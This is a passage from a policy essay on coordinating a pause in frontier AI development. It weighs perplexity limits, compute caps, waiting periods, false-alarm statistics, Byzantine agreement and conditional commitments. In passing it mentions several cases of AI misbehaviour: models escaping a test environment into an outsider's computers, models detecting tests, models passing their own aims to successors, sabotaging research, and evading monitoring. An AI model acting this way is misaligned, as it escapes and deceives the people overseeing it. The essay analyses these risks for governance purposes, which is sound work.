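Models split text into tokens in different ways, and the more tokens a model uses per word, the easier each token is to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the terms in the formula add up to 120 for both before dividing by N. If the first splits the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 170, they score 0.92 and 0.71, and a limit of 0.80 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic first. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference.

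Perplexity scores are also hard to compare when developers measure them on different text. OpenAI used material from its own codebase, which rivals can't see, and Anthropic measures its models on its own data. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. The blog doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build one dataset for everybody. Comparability therefore looks like the easiest objection to fix.

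#### Looking worse on purpose

Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but under a limit they would want them to score badly, which is easy to arrange with log-perplexity. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its log-perplexity is infinite. Auditors would notice that, but a company could use a subtler method. If a model with a score of 0.70 became extremely overconfident on one token in 200, adding 20 to the surprise each time, its average would rise by 20/200 = 0.10, to 0.80, and it would be almost as useful as before.

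To catch such tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, they might not be able to say what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues ask, for example, what should happen if a company trains its model to predict several tokens at once, or changes its tokens for some other reason. Davidmanheim still thinks log-perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

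A stronger model can also score worse without any cheating. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate of two models, because a more confident model also has to be sufficiently more accurate. Suppose one model answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly but is always 99.9 per cent sure, while another answers 80 per cent correctly and is always 80 per cent sure. Their log-perplexities are 0.69 and 0.50, and lower is better, so a limit of 0.60 would stop the weaker model and let the stronger one continue.

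#### Gains after pretraining

The most serious objection to using log-perplexity as a limit is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Much of a model's ability now comes from this stage. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this case on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve in return, but warned that companies can game log-perplexity and that limiting it could push them towards riskier training. Faisal gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

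| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A log-perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. Likewise, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical log-perplexities but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

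Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining. It covers 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same log-perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies' private models behave similarly, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, because companies barred from better pretraining would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone.

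Extra reinforcement learning could also make models more dangerous. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan worries this stage carries a greater risk of models drifting from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would keep log-perplexity and add measures of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, although Faisal presents Kaplan's reply as a rejection. Anthropic had already published figures of this kind about itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. These measures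 are closer than log-perplexity to the danger that worries people, but they are harder to reduce to a number that two rivals would calculate the same way.

The exchange is encouraging because both companies published figures that help their competitors, Anthropic twelve days after OpenAI, without any authority requiring it. But a company gives up much less by publishing a curve than by pausing development at a point on it.

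### An accident

An accident can settle an argument about whether models are dangerous yet. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was serious enough that outside experts asked whether OpenAI had crossed its own threshold for pausing. A joint pause would also have required OpenAI's rivals to stop, whatever OpenAI halted.

The developers changed their conduct somewhat after the break-in, but no agreed rule connected the changes with it. The August lull in releases may have had commercial reasons, and outsiders can't infer anything about training from it. In September, Amodei gave the break-in as one of his reasons for pacing, and Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators. Faisal reports that in late November, four months after the break-in, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about self-improvement. None of these steps stopped a rival's training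 in the weeks after the break-in, when OpenAI and everyone else still had to find out what had gone wrong.

Coordinated pausing might not have done much better. Someone would have had to rule that escaping from a test environment counted as failing a test, and then that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini were similar to the OpenAI models that escaped. Rivals could settle both points beforehand by agreeing, for instance, that they will all pause if any company's model gains unauthorised access to an outsider's computers and the outsider confirms it. Hugging Face could have confirmed the access without OpenAI's consent.

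Such a rule would seldom trigger a pause by mistake, and a company would find it hard to dispute. But it takes effect only after harm has happened and somebody has noticed. A company that could contain an accident on its own premises would have one more reason to keep it secret, because disclosing it would also stop the company's own work.

### False alarms

Test results are more likely than accidents to set off a pause by mistake. Suppose five developers each test their newest model once a quarter, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm about a harmless model. If one alarm stops all five, the chance of a needless pause is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, per round. The chance of at least one needless pause over a year is 64 per cent. With ten developers, the chance per round is 40 per cent.

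Most alarms would then be false. If one developer has a dangerous model in one round out of 50, and the test catches it 80 per cent of the time, only about 7 per cent of stops will be for a real danger. After several needless stops, few companies would take the next alarm seriously.

The developers could ask for more evidence before they stop. The table compares three rules, on the assumption that errors are independent.

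| What stops everybody | Chance of stopping when all models are harmless | Chance of stopping when one model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 23% | 84% |
| Alarms at two developers | 2% | 15% |
| One alarm, confirmed by a second test of the same model | 1% | 64% |

Requiring alarms at two developers before a pause works badly, because a new danger will often appear first in the leader's model and nowhere else. Testing the same model again is a much better way to confirm an alarm. Alaga and Schuett would let a developer bring in more auditors to replicate a result. The second test helps less if it shares the weaknesses of the first, for example if the model detects both times that it is being tested. A second test also takes time, so the developer should stop work on the suspect model at once, while the other developers wait for the second result before deciding whether to pause.

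### Agreeing without a referee

Larsen and colleagues support a limit on log-perplexity if a reasonable third party decides when a company has reached it, but note that Pachocki did not say who that would be. Without a third party, each developer depends on what the others report. Computer scientists have studied this situation since the 1970s, because networked computers also have to agree on what to do when some of them are faulty.

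Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease gave the problem its usual form in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Several generals surround a city and must all attack or all retreat, but some are traitors, who may send different messages to different colleagues. Three developers, A, B and C, could face the same problem. A tells B that its model has failed a test but tells C that it has passed. B then tells C what it heard. C cannot tell whether A gave them different results or B is misreporting what A said.

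A fourth developer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A told them, and each follows the majority. If A is the only liar, all three compare the same three reports and reach the same decision. If one of the three lies about an honest A, the other two still each have two true reports out of three. In general, honest developers can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of the group. Tolerating one liar therefore requires at least four developers, and tolerating two requires at least seven. Five frontier developers could tolerate only one.

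Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit. If A signs both of its contradictory messages, B and C can prove that A is lying as soon as they compare the messages, and honest parties can agree no matter how many others lie. Developers should therefore sign their test results and post them where all their rivals can read them. This takes little effort and prevents a company from reporting different results to different rivals.

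Byzantine agreement makes honest parties act on the same report, whether or not it is true, so it does not prevent a company from telling all of them the same false story. If company A signs a false report of "passed" and sends it to everyone, they all agree on it and continue, though the signature is useful later as evidence against A. The analogy also fails because Lamport and his colleagues assume that some generals are loyal whatever happens. Among developers, any company may turn dishonest when cheating becomes profitable enough, and several may do so at once.

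An outside examiner can check whether a signed statement is true, which the signature alone can't show, but rivals may have to trust the examiner's conclusion without seeing the evidence. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. A rival would likewise struggle to check a declaration that Anthropic had, or had not, reached a tripwire. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so two competent examiners might have disagreed about what it showed. A mutual auditor would help, because the rivals would at least have chosen it together and would know that it judged them all in the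 same way.

Honest developers can still fail to stop together if each is unsure what the others know. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals will win only if they attack at the same time, but they can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but won't move without a reply. The second replies but can't be sure that his reply arrived, so he wants a confirmation. The first sends one, but then can't be sure that it arrived.

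No number of messages can guarantee that both generals attack together. If any plan worked, there would be one that needed the fewest messages. The last messenger in that plan may be captured, and the general who sent him will attack anyway, since he never learns whether the message arrived. The plan therefore works only if the other general also attacks without that message. But then the last message is unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used the fewest messages.

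The same thing can happen to companies that each promise to stop after the others have confirmed that they are stopping. Fixing a start date in advance removes the need for confirmations. The developers could agree, while they can still meet and talk, that all of them will stop on 1 March unless every one of them has posted a signed, audited pass by then. Nobody would have to announce bad news about its own model, because the pause would start if any developer posted nothing.

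The analogy with the generals is otherwise poor. Companies have telephones and public websites, and when they can all see a notice being posted, each knows that the others have seen it too, which a messenger cannot achieve. They also don't need to act at the same instant, because a developer that stops a day before its rivals loses only a day, while a general who attacks alone loses his army. False messages are a much bigger problem for AI companies than lost ones.

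A default stop also lets any member halt the others by posting no results. A company that has fallen behind might want to do this, because if the stop were a limit on log-perplexity, it could keep training until it reached the limit while the leader waited there. The developers could prevent this by having the auditor post the results and by expelling any company that refused to let the auditor in before the deadline.

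## What developers stop doing and how much time it buys

After a trigger, "stop" can mean anything from postponing one training run to idling every chip that isn't serving customers. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) divides the options into input limits, which reduce the resources that go into development; safety gates, which a model must clear before development continues; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. He would combine all three in sequence, but he opposes a pause because he thinks halting and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder. Coordinated pausing after a failed test is a safety gate. Most of the other proposals limit an input, such as training runs, compute or the use of the newest models in development.

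### Halting large training runs

The narrowest restriction forbids training runs above a certain size. Developers can still run small experiments, collect data, build better tools around existing models and look for better training methods. The staff and chips meant for the large run will probably move to that work. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) contrasts this with a wider pause that also stops small-scale capabilities research. He would let the pausing company decide which work to stop based on how its own teams are organized, and would move researchers to products or to alignment, which means making models do what people intend. This would cause less disruption, but a rival with different teams would find the restriction hard to copy or check.

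The narrow version also creates a buildup of better methods that nobody has used yet, which Lifland (2026) calls a software overhang in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. If new methods double what a developer gets out of each chip-hour every six months, its first run after a six-month halt will do as well as one on twice as many chips would have done before. The developer therefore jumps to roughly where it would have been without the halt. The only lasting delay comes from slower research, because researchers had to work with older AI models during the halt. If that slowed them by 10 per cent, a six-month halt would delay later models by 18 days.

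According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and only if developers can then largely catch up with the old trend. A government could lift a restriction gradually, but an agreement among rivals will end suddenly if it collapses because somebody cheated, so rivals have more reason to worry about overhang. Others might also steal the methods that developers leave unused during the halt.

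Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a restriction harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained before it. They add that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. A compute cap leaves developers with chips they can return to research, and a waiting period leaves them with capable models they have not yet used.

### A waiting period for new models

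In Amodei's November essay, as quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait. Meanwhile, the developer could sell the new model to customers, and its researchers could keep working with older ones.

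elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, separate such a lag from a freeze, under which no model above a fixed level of capability may do AI research, however old it is. Lifland and colleagues suggested a lag of about nine months in August. Under a lag, the public would probably get each model before the developer's own researchers could use it, the reverse of the usual order. It would also postpone the day when a model is able to sabotage AI research or shape its successor to suit itself.

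Customers create a loophole, because an outside firm could use the new model for AI research and pass the results back to the developer, or the developer could use a competitor's newest public model. Extending the lag to outside use would close the loophole, but it would require inspecting what customers do.

How much a waiting period slows things depends on how fast they were going. Suppose that the speed of progress is proportional to the capability of the AI model doing the research. Without a wait, capability grows exponentially at some rate g. With a wait of length L, the research always depends on a model from L ago, and the new growth rate s satisfies

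s · e^(sL) = g.

A two-month wait would lengthen a capability doubling time of 12 months to 13.3 months, and one of 2 months to 3.1 months, an increase of more than half. As Lifland and colleagues noticed, people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast therefore give up little by accepting the rule, because they expect it would hardly slow progress.

### A cap on research compute

A compute cap limits the share of a developer's chips that may work on capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of how a company might divide its compute before and after:

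| Use | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research here means any work that makes models even slightly more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experimenting with algorithms, producing and filtering data, training better models, and running AI assistants that help with any of these. The definition has many edge cases.

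Lifland and colleagues' August version avoids part of this problem. It requires developers to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on customers and 25 per cent on safety research whose code and results they publish, which leaves at most 5 per cent for everything else. A developer that did capabilities research on the published share would be using its own compute for results that all its competitors could use too. But safety researchers might avoid testing their developer's best methods for fear of leaking them, which would make their work less useful.

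Developers could also take the extra compute for safety research from what they use to serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model to compare this with taking it from capabilities research, which delays new capabilities and so gives safety knowledge more time to build up. Taking it from customers causes no such delay. Even so, in the baseline case, moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. The best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. This challenges the case for compute caps, though the result depends on how quickly compute produces safety knowledge, which is hard to know in advance.

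A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research also loosens as a company buys chips. Cutting that share from 66 to 15 per cent is a 4.4-fold reduction, but a developer that doubles its total compute every year would make up the difference in just over two years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the growth of compute instead of its division, and finds that halving that growth would halve the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. On that model, slower chip purchases would slow progress for as long as they lasted, while a single cut in the research share would cause a one-time delay. But the model excludes a takeoff driven by software alone, which is the case that most worries supporters of a cap.

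### Stopping capabilities research altogether

The simplest full stop requires developers to use their compute only to serve customers and leave the rest idle. Lifland and colleagues consider it a stopgap until something better is ready. It would prevent frontier training, but companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

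Taken literally, the rule also ends any safety research that needs chips, though such research is much of the reason for the pause. Exempting it brings back the difficulty of telling it apart from capabilities research. The pause may also come too early. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can predict exactly when extra time will be most valuable, and that a pause that starts and ends before that period may add no time to it, or even shorten it. The essay argues instead for limits that can be tightened or loosened, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate.

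### How much delay to expect

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Lifland, Larsen and Dean belong to, published estimates for several of these restrictions in November and December 2026. Full automation of AI research means, roughly, that a company would rather have only AIs as researchers than the best human researchers working without AI.

| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
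| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period, the length Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months to the first; 3.5 to 5 months to the second |
| 15 per cent compute cap from January 2027 | About a year, to the rapid phase of AI improving AI |

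All the figures except the last are medians. Lifland says the figures for the 60- to 90-day period are highly uncertain, with a wide distribution behind each. He also thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the six-week delay. Larsen and Dean call the figure for the cap a rough estimate and are not very confident in any detail of their proposal.

The six-week delay gains only two or three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of its length, because research continues throughout. The waiting periods gain more because they apply repeatedly. Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid much of the wait by upgrading in small steps.

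The estimates also assume that progress will be very fast without a restriction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that full automation of AI research will probably come in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave a chance of under 4 per cent that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, the speed-up they now infer from a report by METR. They could not establish why their model had been wrong. If progress is slower than they now expect, a waiting period will gain less time than the table suggests.

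The cause of the acceleration also matters. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026) puts the share below half in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, because the company would have had good reason to give its more productive researchers more compute as well. If Tadepalli is right, a waiting period would slow progress less than METR's guess implies, and a compute cap would slow it more.

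In one formula that Tadepalli uses, the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research compute falls from 66 to 15 per cent of total compute and labour stays the same, progress slows to 51 per cent of its original speed. But AI systems that do research run on the same chips. If they did all the labour and their numbers fell in proportion to research compute, progress would slow to 23 per cent of its original speed.

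This may explain part of the disagreement with an earlier, more sceptical study. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and doubted that compute caps alone would achieve much. Human researchers did the work behind those models, and a cap on chips doesn't reduce the number of researchers.

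### What a developer loses if a rival cheats

The more a restriction delays developers when everyone complies, the further behind a compliant developer falls when another cheats. Suppose two developers start level, one cheats from the first day, and the other finds out after six months. The last column below shows how far behind the compliant developer would then be, in months of the cheat's progress. It uses the AI Futures Project's figure for the training halt, scaled up to six months, and the two formulas above for the waiting period and the cap.

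| Restriction | What the others have to check | Loss after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to large training runs | That no large run is under way on any chips | About 0.4 months |
| Two-month waiting period | Which models do which work, inside and outside the company | 0.6 to 2.2 months |
| 15 per cent compute cap | How much compute goes to each kind of work | 2.9 to 4.6 months |
| Full stop | That all working chips serve customers | 6 months |

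The full stop buys the most time and is the simplest to check, because nobody needs to sort one kind of research from another. It also costs a loyal developer the most, so it needs the fastest detection. The training halt is cheap for the opposite reason. Its overhang preserves most of the research, which makes the halt weak as a safety measure but easier to join, since a developer that has been cheated can soon catch up. (It would still need time to train a model, and the cheat would have the better one until then.)

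Under a compute cap, developers can use the chips taken from research to serve paying customers, a commercial advantage the table leaves out. Leicht reports that Mark Zuckerberg suggested shifting some of Meta's compute this way, and adds that cynics might see little sacrifice in that, since Meta is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs. The cap is harder on a company whose lead depends on research.

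Political feasibility aside, elifland and romeo would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, since the cap slows research immediately and the lag has longer-term benefits. If they had to choose, they think caps are about as good or slightly better, but the difference is so small that they would push for whichever was more feasible. For rivals who distrust each other, I expect the choice to depend on which is easier to check. The lag looks harder to check because an auditor has to know which model did the work as well as what the work was for.

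### Compute caps or safety evidence

Amodei would rather block the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities unless safety and security improve to match. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would also rather block the internal use of risky models than move compute away from research. Lifland disagrees with Amodei and argues for compute caps, at least for now.

In August, Lifland and colleagues still thought that limits based on evidence of risk would be the best regime if someone could run it well. A constant cap gains most of its time while models are fairly weak, but they would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models are capable enough to help with safety research. Risk-based limits also give developers a reason to take specific precautions. For example, a developer that catches its model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor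 should withdraw that model, and slower research alone doesn't make anyone do so.

But a limit on risk needs someone to estimate the risk. In their example, a takeoff at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes control, and good regulation lowers that to about 40 per cent. With three frontier companies, this works out at about 1 per cent per company per month. No test can reliably distinguish 1 per cent from 2 per cent, yet the difference would decide whether a company had to stop. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could do the same to punish a company it disliked.

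A cap leaves less to argue about, though Leicht thinks input limits are fairly easy to game. Capping every developer at the same percentage would also burden them unequally. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, so if each could use only 15 per cent of its compute for research, the American developer would still have 3.5 times as much for research. The Chinese developer may well refuse a rule that keeps it behind. A limit in chip-hours would treat them equally, but the leader would give up most of its advantage.

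## Promises to pause if others do

No developer wants to be the only one that pauses. A conditional commitment protects against this, because it takes effect only once enough others are pausing too. But the condition can also prevent a pause from starting, because every developer may keep training its next models while waiting for proof that the others have stopped.

### Five developers with different conditions

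Suppose that five developers want different amounts of company before they pause:

| Developer | Pauses if at least this many others do |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 2 |
| D | 3 |
| E | Never pauses |

If A, B, C and D all pause, each of them sees three others pausing, which is enough for all four. None of them wants to leave and E doesn't want to join, so the group is stable. But it is also stable for nobody to pause, because even A, the most willing, won't pause unless at least one other developer does.

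A pause will start if A, B and C stop at the same time, because D will then follow. If only A and B stop, enough others have paused to meet C's condition but not B's, so the outcome depends on whether C joins before B resumes development.

If D required four others to pause instead of three, its condition could never be met, because E will never pause. The group would shrink to A, B and C. If B then required three others instead of two, B would leave, C would follow because only A remained, and A would leave last. In general, the largest possible group has k members, where k is the highest number such that at least k developers would each pause if k − 1 others did.

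Binding promises can get the larger group to pause without anyone having to move first. Each developer signs a contract that says how many other signatories must be bound for it to be bound too. These conditions are circular, since A's promise depends on B's, which depends on A's and C's. The contract therefore needs a rule that the largest group whose conditions are all met must pause. Otherwise, a lawyer could argue just as well that nobody is bound, because nobody was bound before. With the original conditions, the rule binds A, B, C and D as soon as the last of them signs.

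### The temptation to ask for too much

So far each developer has stated its condition honestly, but one could exaggerate its condition in the hope that the others will pause without it. Suppose a developer loses 5 by pausing, and each developer that pauses gives all five a safety benefit worth 2. If A, B, C and D pause, each of them gets 4 × 2 − 5 = 3. If D drops out and the other three are still bound to pause, D gets 6 and they get 1 each, so D would rather drop out.

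The others can prevent this by setting stricter conditions themselves. If A, B and C each promise to pause only if three others do, D's departure releases them all from their promises and D gets 0, so D stays. But because the pause then depends on every member, one departure, even a forced one, ends it for everyone.

The strict condition is less convincing if the developers can renegotiate. After D leaves, A, B and C would each get 1 from pausing as a group of three and 0 from racing, so they would still be better off pausing. If D expects them to sign a new contract to pause without it, D will leave after all.

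Reischmann and Oechssler studied this kind of bargaining in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings* (2018). Each member of a group states how many members must contribute before he or she will, and the mechanism carries out the largest set of contributions that these statements allow. They proved that if people keep revising their statements to do better for themselves, and avoid statements that others could exploit, the group settles on efficient outcomes, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In their laboratory experiments, groups that used the mechanism contributed considerably more than groups whose members decided for themselves whether to give.

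That is encouraging, but the participants played repeatedly for small sums and could learn from failed rounds, while developers may get only a few rounds before one has a decisive lead. The mechanism also enforced promises, so participants could not break them.

### Contracts and treaties that wait for enough members

People make a conditional promise when they back a project on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which charges them only if the project reaches its funding goal. Economists call this an assurance contract. Backers don't risk paying for a project that falls short of its goal, though some people may still hold back and let others pay. In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts*, Tabarrok (1998) added a bonus for everyone who signs, paid only if too few people sign.

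In the example with costs of 5, suppose the contract takes effect only if A, B, C and D all sign, and a sponsor pays each signatory 1 if it doesn't take effect. D gets 3 by signing if the other three also sign, and 1 if they don't. It gets 0 if it refuses, whatever the others do. All four should therefore sign, and the sponsor pays nothing. But if the sponsor wrongly believed that E would join and required five signatures, it would owe the other four 1 each.

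Governments put similar conditions into treaties. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after at least 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Because the United States, with about 36 per cent, stayed out, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had about 17 per cent. It took effect in February 2005, three months after Russia ratified it.

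The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead requires ratification by 44 named states. Several, including the United States, China and India, have never ratified it, so the treaty has never come into force. Naming every important party gives each one a veto, just as developer D gives E a veto by insisting that E take part. Kyoto's condition could be met even if one large party refused, but the resulting treaty did not bind the largest emitter. A pause agreement could use a similar condition by requiring, say, four developers that together hold 70 per cent of the compute used for frontier training.

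### What the theorems assume

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) proves that conditional promises can, in principle, let two players reach any feasible pair of payoffs in which each gets at least what it could guarantee itself. Each player can choose a device that acts for it and responds to the other player's device, or decline to commit. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the reachable outcomes include a joint pause, worth 3 to each player.

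The theorem also allows an outcome in which both developers race, worth 1 to each, and one in which B always pauses while A continues a third of the time, worth about 3.7 to A and 2 to B. It therefore shows that a pause is possible, but not that it is likely. The rivals still have to choose among these arrangements, and each will prefer the ones that favour it.

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gives a simple example of such a device. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. One possible program pauses if the other program is identical to it and continues otherwise. If both players submit this program, both pause. A player that submits anything else faces a rival that continues, and gets at most 1 instead of 3.

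If the programs cooperate only when their texts are identical, an extra space in one of them would be enough to start a race. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) showed in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that programs with different texts can also cooperate, if each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate and cooperates when it finds one.

These schemes make different demands on the parties:

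| Scheme | What makes the promise binding | What someone must be able to read |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance contract | An organiser who can collect the money | How many people have signed |
| Treaty with minimum participation | International law, with weak enforcement | Which states have ratified |
| Conditional contribution mechanism | A computer that carries out the statements | Everyone's stated condition |
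| Commitment folk theorem | Devices that act automatically | The other player's device |
| Program equilibrium | A computer that runs the programs | The full text of the other program |

Anyone can read a company's published policy, but the managers who carry it out can reinterpret or repeal it. An AI developer could sign an enforceable contract with its rivals if competition law allowed it, but the promises made so far are statements of policy and intention.

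### What the companies have said

The most explicit promise came in June 2026, when Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to "slow down or temporarily pause, if other developers at or near the frontier" verifiably did so too. This would require systems that did not yet exist, which would let developers confirm that the others had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, promised to help build them.

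"Expect" is a weak word for a promise, because a company can truthfully say it expects to pause and later find that circumstances have changed. The essay states that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but does not specify any of these.

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) called the offer a vague willingness to participate. It pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the essay appeared, and released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models five days after. The releases did not break the promise, because nobody else had paused, but they show how little a conditional promise constrains a developer while its condition is unmet. No rival made a matching promise that month, and OpenAI had just argued that elected governments, not any single company,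 should decide the pace of AI.

Hassabis set an even stricter condition in Davos, where he said he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. In September, Altman and Musk endorsed pacing without saying how many rivals would need to join.

Amodei's own condition for pausing has been unclear. In the essay in which he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, he also promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The promise, as Lifland quotes it, did not mention rivals. A week later Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei supported a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. He may see no conflict, since a pause can be desirable on terms that he thinks nobody can achieve. But a rival could draw several different conclusions from these statements about what would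 make Anthropic stop.

Leaders who would pause only if every competitor did are in the same position as D after it raised its demand to four. A single company that won't pause, like E, is enough to release them all from their promises. A promise to pause if any three of five named rivals did would commit a company to more, and its condition would be much easier to meet.

### The commitment that Anthropic withdrew

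Anthropic used to promise more than this, and its promise did not depend on what rivals did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The last version before the change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

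A developer that would pause alone, which in the example is a condition of zero others, can be very valuable. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot alone, a second will riot if one other does, a third if two do, and so on, so the first rioter sets off all the rest. But if the second person needs two others instead of one, the first riots alone. If developer A would pause alone, B with one other, C with two and D with three, A's pause would bring in the other three. With the conditions in the first table, A would pause and nobody would follow.

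On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. An appendix listed what it would do in response to competitors.

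| Promise | Condition about rivals | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to February 2026 | None | Not train or deploy dangerous models until safeguards were adequate |
| Version 3.0, when Anthropic leads | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
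| Version 3.0, when rivals are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| June 2026 statement | Others at or near the frontier verifiably slow or pause | "Expect" to slow or pause |

(The appendix also covers a rival that adopts one better safeguard. Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay anything.)

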